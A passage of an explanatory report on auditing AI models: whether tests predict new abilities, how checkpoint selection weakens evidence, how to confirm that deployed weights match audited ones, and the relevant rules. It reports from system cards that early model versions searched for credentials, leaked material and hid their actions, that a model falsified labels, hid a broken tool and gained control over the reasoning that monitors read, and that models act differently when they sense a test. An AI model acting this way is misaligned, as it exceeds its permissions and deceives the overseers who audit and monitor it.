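steps left ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At H = 0.709 this gives about 5,500 steps, but the 95% interval for a single run is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so generalisation could be imminent or more than 11,000 steps away. The study's reported average error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made one step before the event. Entropy did better than the six other predictors in the study, including the weight norm. However, the study left out the number of steps already trained, which is the obvious baseline because the time remaining falls by one with every step.

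To test whether falling entropy causes generalisation, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's own, which kept the entropy high. The networks took 19,420 steps on average to generalise. When the researchers also rescaled the weights to follow their usual norm, 28 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 steps, taking 22,664 on average. The weight norm therefore doesn't explain the delay. But mixing in activations from an unrelated example also makes every training example harder to classify, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention may have had other side effects.

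The measure also gave a false alarm. In a simple network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 as the activations became simpler, but test accuracy on addition stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, all ten transformers generalised, but the alarm preceded generalisation in only five of them. The researchers blame the 1,000-step window, which was too long for networks that generalised after about 4,400 steps. The window would therefore need adjusting for each task, which is hard for an ability that has never appeared before.

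The study didn't test language models. A convincing test on them would require choosing the measure and its threshold in advance, then checking whether the measure predicts new abilities in models that weren't used to choose either. The studies of OLMoE's routing and of the local learning coefficient both identified their patterns only afterwards.

False alarms matter because important changes are probably rare. Suppose researchers divide a long training run into 1,000 stretches, and dangerous abilities emerge in ten of them. An alarm that goes off in 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest would give nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If each alarm leads to a full round of expert testing, most rounds will find nothing, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Using the alarm to add tests to a regular schedule is safer than using it to decide when to skip them.

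OpenAI already accepts substantial overhead to monitor models' activations for dangerous behaviour as it happens. Its classifiers inspect the activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. The classifiers don't show whether a new ability is forming during training.

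### Choosing among checkpoints makes a pass weaker evidence

If developers keep training until a checkpoint passes, frequent testing raises the chance that they accept a flawed one by luck. For example, if each flawed checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent flawed checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The last column of the table shows how much this weakens the evidence, assuming that a training run produces either only flawed checkpoints or only sound ones, that these two cases are equally likely beforehand, and that sound checkpoints always pass.

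| Checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one flawed checkpoint passes | Chance that a checkpoint chosen for passing is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |

With 50 checkpoints, a pass is almost worthless, because the chance of a flaw is nearly the same 50% as before the test.

Real checkpoints aren't independent. Neighbouring ones have similar weights and nearly the same training history, so if one passes because the test happens not to trigger its flaw, the next will probably pass for the same reason. If all 20 checkpoints behaved identically, the chance of at least one lucky pass would stay at 5%. If they were equivalent to four independent checkpoints, it would be 19%.

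Using evaluation results to guide training can make a flawed checkpoint more likely to pass. After each failure, developers change the training to help the next checkpoint pass. The change may remove the flaw, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations like those in the test. Suppose the flaw remains, and a flawed checkpoint's chance of passing rises by five percentage points each round, from 5% in the first to 25% in the fifth. The chance of at least one pass in the five rounds is then 56%, compared with 23% if the chance had stayed at 5% each round.

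Frequent testing is still useful. Early tests can find a problem while it is easy to fix, and many of the fixes will be real. Tests throughout training can also expose a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour, since it would probably have made mistakes while learning to hide it. The harm comes from selecting a checkpoint by its result and then treating that result as the only one. A developer can avoid this by reporting all 20 results. If flawed checkpoints each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect one pass and 19 failures.

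Developers can also hold some tests back and run them only on the final candidate, for the same reason that engineers keep test data separate from validation data. If a flawed checkpoint has an independent 5% chance of passing the held-out test, the chance that one of 20 flawed checkpoints gets through falls from 64% with the ordinary test alone to about 3% with both. The two results will be close to independent only if the held-out test differs substantially from the tests used during training. An outside organisation could write the held-out test and keep it secret.

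A held-out test works fully only once. If the candidate fails and the developers use the result to fix it, they need a new test for the next candidate. Holding tests back also doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for the company's standard tests, which OpenAI supplements with monitoring during training and internal use and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

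## Does the audited checkpoint match the deployed one?

A saved checkpoint is a file of numbers that stay the same until someone changes them. Answering questions doesn't normally update the weights, so a deployed model can't grok, lose an ability or move to a flatter solution by itself. If a company deploys the exact file that an auditor tested and runs it the way the auditor did, the audit's results apply to the deployed model.

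The deployed model differs from the audited one if the company keeps training after the audit, quantises the weights, or averages them with those of other checkpoints. Even if the weights stay the same, the deployed system can also differ if the company changes the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), the tools the model can use, the safety filters around it, or the routing that decides which model or setting handles a request.

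### Three grades of match

It helps to distinguish three grades of match between an audited model and a deployed one:

- **Identical weights:** the company deploys the audited weights in the audited configuration.
- **Same weights, another configuration:** the weights are the audited ones, but the prompt, tools, filters or reasoning settings differ.
- **Further-trained weights:** the company has continued training since the audit. Averaged and quantised weights belong here too, because they also differ from the audited ones.

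Identical weights don't always give identical answers. Models usually pick each word at random according to their predicted probabilities, and small rounding differences between machines can change the pick when two words are almost equally likely. If the audited and deployed checkpoints match exactly, they assign the same probabilities to the possible answers, apart from these rounding differences.

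Changing the configuration can matter a great deal. The table gives examples from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). System cards are developers' reports on their tests of a new model.

| Model | Change in configuration | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning effort raised from low to maximum | Command-line tasks solved | 55.1% | 65.4% |
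| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rules added on when to ask for approval | Office tasks with a misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same kind of rules added | Office tasks with a misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access settings for vetted security staff | Proof-of-concept exploit tasks completed | 2.4% | 92% |

The last row shows why an audit has to specify the configuration. An auditor with ordinary access would conclude that Astra almost never completes these tasks, while one with the vetted settings would conclude that it nearly always does.

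A company can allow for such differences by testing a stronger configuration than it deploys. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) bases the model's cybersecurity rating on tests at very high reasoning effort, although OpenAI deploys the model at low effort. This is cautious if more reasoning makes the model more capable, which it usually does. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort.

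A model can also be deployed in several configurations at once. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra can pause some conversations automatically, but it can't pause API requests that lack a persistent conversation identifier. An audit of the chat product therefore doesn't fully cover the same weights used through an API.

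### What developers disclose about versions

OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 covers two checkpoints. According to its *Scope of testing* section, OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint for its tests of dangerous capabilities and for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour. It ran its other safety tests, including those on the model's written reasoning and on multiple languages, on the version released on 5 December 2024.

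Between the two versions, OpenAI gave the model further post-training to improve how it followed instructions and formatted its answers. The base model stayed the same, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. That is plausible for a small update, but better instruction following can raise a score on a capability test. Rerunning some of the dangerous-capability tests on the released version would check this directly.

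For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, as well as the final release candidate. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its capability assessment, and many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Other results are for the final, public version unless otherwise noted in the system card.

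Suppose one snapshot scores 60 on biology and 40 on cybersecurity, and the released model scores 55 on both. The highest scores are 60 and 55, a combination that no single model achieved. Taking the highest score in each subject is a cautious way to estimate what the released model might be able to do. It doesn't work as well for tendencies such as deception, because later training may have removed a bad tendency seen in an early snapshot, or introduced one that no earlier snapshot had.

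An audit that pools transcripts from several versions of a model can also leave little evidence about the released one. To look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. If each version supplied a quarter of the sample, only 250 transcripts would come from the released model.

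The differences between versions mattered more for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to a limited set of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. The exceptions include some important outside tests:

- External testers used an early snapshot for a set of cybersecurity tests. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.
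- A comparison with other companies' models on Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, used an earlier version. Anthropic expected the final version to be more robust.
- Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, also tested earlier versions. When told to pursue only a given goal in a competitive setting, they acted more aggressively than two previous Claude models.

The early cybersecurity results are a reasonable rough minimum for the final model's abilities, since further training rarely removes such skills by accident. The results on aggressive behaviour are harder to apply to the final model, because Anthropic changed the training several times to reduce reckless actions.

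Earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials they weren't meant to have, published internal material against a user's wishes and, in rare cases, tried to hide what they had done. All the severe incidents occurred before Anthropic introduced some of its most effective training changes. Anthropic found no clear case of a cover-up by the final version, though it doesn't believe the reckless tendencies are completely gone. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also attributes the rare cases of active obfuscation to earlier versions.

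However, Anthropic had deployed those earlier versions too. After a 24-hour alignment review, it made the first one available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before publishing the system card. It also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky these models were when it first deployed them internally. A system card that describes the final snapshot can't serve as an audit of an earlier snapshot that staff are already using.

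OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has identified the versions used in several outside tests. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version" for three days. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. SecureBio's main scores on biological knowledge came from the pre-release checkpoint with the safety classifiers switched off.

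OpenAI built two of its own alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so those tests can't have influenced the training. But the card doesn't list the checkpoint used for every in-house test. "Representative" is OpenAI's own description, and a reader can't check it without knowing what changed after Apollo's test and how any changes affected the results.

### When the scores change but the weights don't

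When a developer corrects a score in a system card after release, the model hasn't necessarily changed. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of online research, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because better cheating detection had found three more invalid solutions. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a mistake in its test setup.

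Some corrections concern what was tested. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to that model, because Claude Opus 4.6 had produced it. Three days after publishing the accompanying risk update, Anthropic clarified that its red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The second correction matters more because, without it, readers could have trusted the monitoring too much.

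A model's public name doesn't always identify one version. In its cards for Astra and GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than those it first launched. The original Astra card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs, while a later appendix gives 7.3%. OpenAI had updated the test in between, but without exact version labels, a reader can't rule out that the model had changed too.

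OpenAI also added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model is the same but the configuration is new, and OpenAI reran several alignment tests for it. In 2.5 to 3.3% of runs with time budgets from four minutes to a simulated year, Astra failed to mention that its search tool was broken, compared with 1.6% of runs at its maximum reasoning budget. It worked around warnings at nearly the same rate.

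OpenAI did not report new tests of dangerous capabilities for dots, and carried over Astra's ratings instead. The cybersecurity rating can't be too low, since Astra was already at the highest level, Critical. In biology, Astra was one level lower, at High. An agent that can work for longer and delegate tasks might be more capable in biology, so new tests would be more informative there.

### Checking the weights with a hash

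The simplest way to check whether two sets of weights are identical is to compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit in a file of a trillion weights would change its code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same code.

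An auditor can compute a hash of the weights during the test and publish it without revealing the weights. When the company deploys the model, the auditor or the company's servers compute the hash again. If the hashes match, the files are identical. The same method can confirm that the system prompt, tool descriptions and filter settings haven't changed.

A hash can't show how much two files differ, because a harmless change in file format alters it as completely as a month of further training. If the company quantises the model before deployment, the auditor has to test and hash the quantised file, or repeat the conversion and check that it gives the same result. Quantisation makes small changes to the weights, and heavily trained models can be especially sensitive to them.

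Outsiders also need evidence that the company is using the hashed file to answer their questions. Some processors can provide this through remote attestation, in which they sign a statement about the software and data they have loaded. Without such a statement or direct access to the servers, a published hash shows only that the company has the audited file.

### Comparing the outputs

Someone who can reach a model only through an API can compare its answers with reference answers collected from the audited version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question of whether two sets of answers come from the same probabilities. Their best tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

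MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are reference answers, y and y′ are answers from the API, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, answers from different models are as similar on average as answers from the same model, and the result is zero.

Suppose the audited model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the deployed model answers "yes" 70% of the time. Let k be 1 for two identical answers and 0 for different ones. The average of k is 0.52 for two answers from the audited model, 0.58 for two from the deployed model, and 0.54 for one from each, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. With only a few answers, chance could easily produce a difference this large. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 356 answers from each model to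 have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Using many prompts makes the test much more efficient, because small differences on each prompt add up. With an average of ten samples per prompt, a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, such as quantisation and fine-tuning. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, whose reference weights are public. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the reference weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce only about one or two such results on average.

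A company could make a substitution harder to detect by sending only a tenth of requests to the changed model. In the example, the share of "yes" answers would then be 61% instead of 70%, and the test would need about 37,500 answers from each source, roughly a hundred times as many. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, likewise found that partial substitution and quantised models are hard to detect with tests based only on text.

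Tests are more sensitive if the API also reveals the probabilities the model assigns to next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request one token per query and compare the average log-probabilities over time. Their method can detect changes as small as one fine-tuning step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many APIs don't provide these probabilities.

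Detecting a difference doesn't show that it matters. One step of fine-tuning may have no practical effect, and a new system prompt can change the answers as much as new weights do. An output comparison can therefore show that an audit may be out of date, but it can't show which grade of match remains. It also can't rule out a change that affects only untested prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase.

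### How much a clean result leaves open

Even if the audited and deployed models match exactly, a test without failures doesn't show that failures never happen. If a model fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/n.

| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
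|---|---|---|
| 151 | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row covers a test of dots in which OpenAI observed no misaligned behaviour across 151 tasks. The third covers a test by Apollo in which Astra, after being told what harm inaccurate data would cause, produced no false data labels in 20,000 runs.

In Apollo's baseline version of that test, without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In small samples, an earlier checkpoint and the released model could therefore both show no failures even if one failed much more often than the other.

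Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes even more data. An evaluator would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. OpenAI has compared two different models on this scale. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with the earlier conversation held fixed, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produce the next turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. The same method could compare a near-final checkpoint with the released one.

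These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when a run looks like a test, neither repeating the test nor confirming that the checkpoints' hashes match will correct the resulting error.

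### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most specific rules on updates. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, and update it if something materially undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power for answering requests.

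When a company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. The code therefore covers both further-trained weights and new configurations. Its main weakness is that the company first decides whether a change is material.

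In the EU and California, a model can keep the same legal identity after a small update, even though its hash changes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, later training by the same company generally belongs to the original model's life cycle. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

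*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Developers could use that time to fix problems, but they could also train the model further. The government would need to know what changed after its tests and be able to repeat the relevant ones on the final version. According to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell whether it provides for this.

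Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. To make their findings traceable, they could record a hash of the weights, the full configuration and the date of each test, and list the later changes that would require a new test.

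### Has a plateau ever caused a mismatch?

No public evidence shows that changes during a loss plateau have made the deployed version of a frontier model differ from the audited one. Where developers have explained differences between versions, they describe deliberate changes. OpenAI trained o1 further to improve its formatting and instruction following, and Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview to reduce reckless behaviour.

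The closest example of an unplanned change comes from Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the model got better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning as this training went on, which could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by directly grading the reasoning to any significant extent, and is still investigating. An audit early in that training could have underestimated the ability. But OpenAI doesn't link the change to a plateau in any loss, and it measured and disclosed the ability when it released Astra.

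A loss plateau could contribute to a mismatch if a company audited a near-final checkpoint, then kept training on the assumption that a flat loss meant little was changing. The experiments on small networks show that this assumption can be wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever been wrong for a frontier model, because developers rarely publish the training loss alongside safety results from successive checkpoints.
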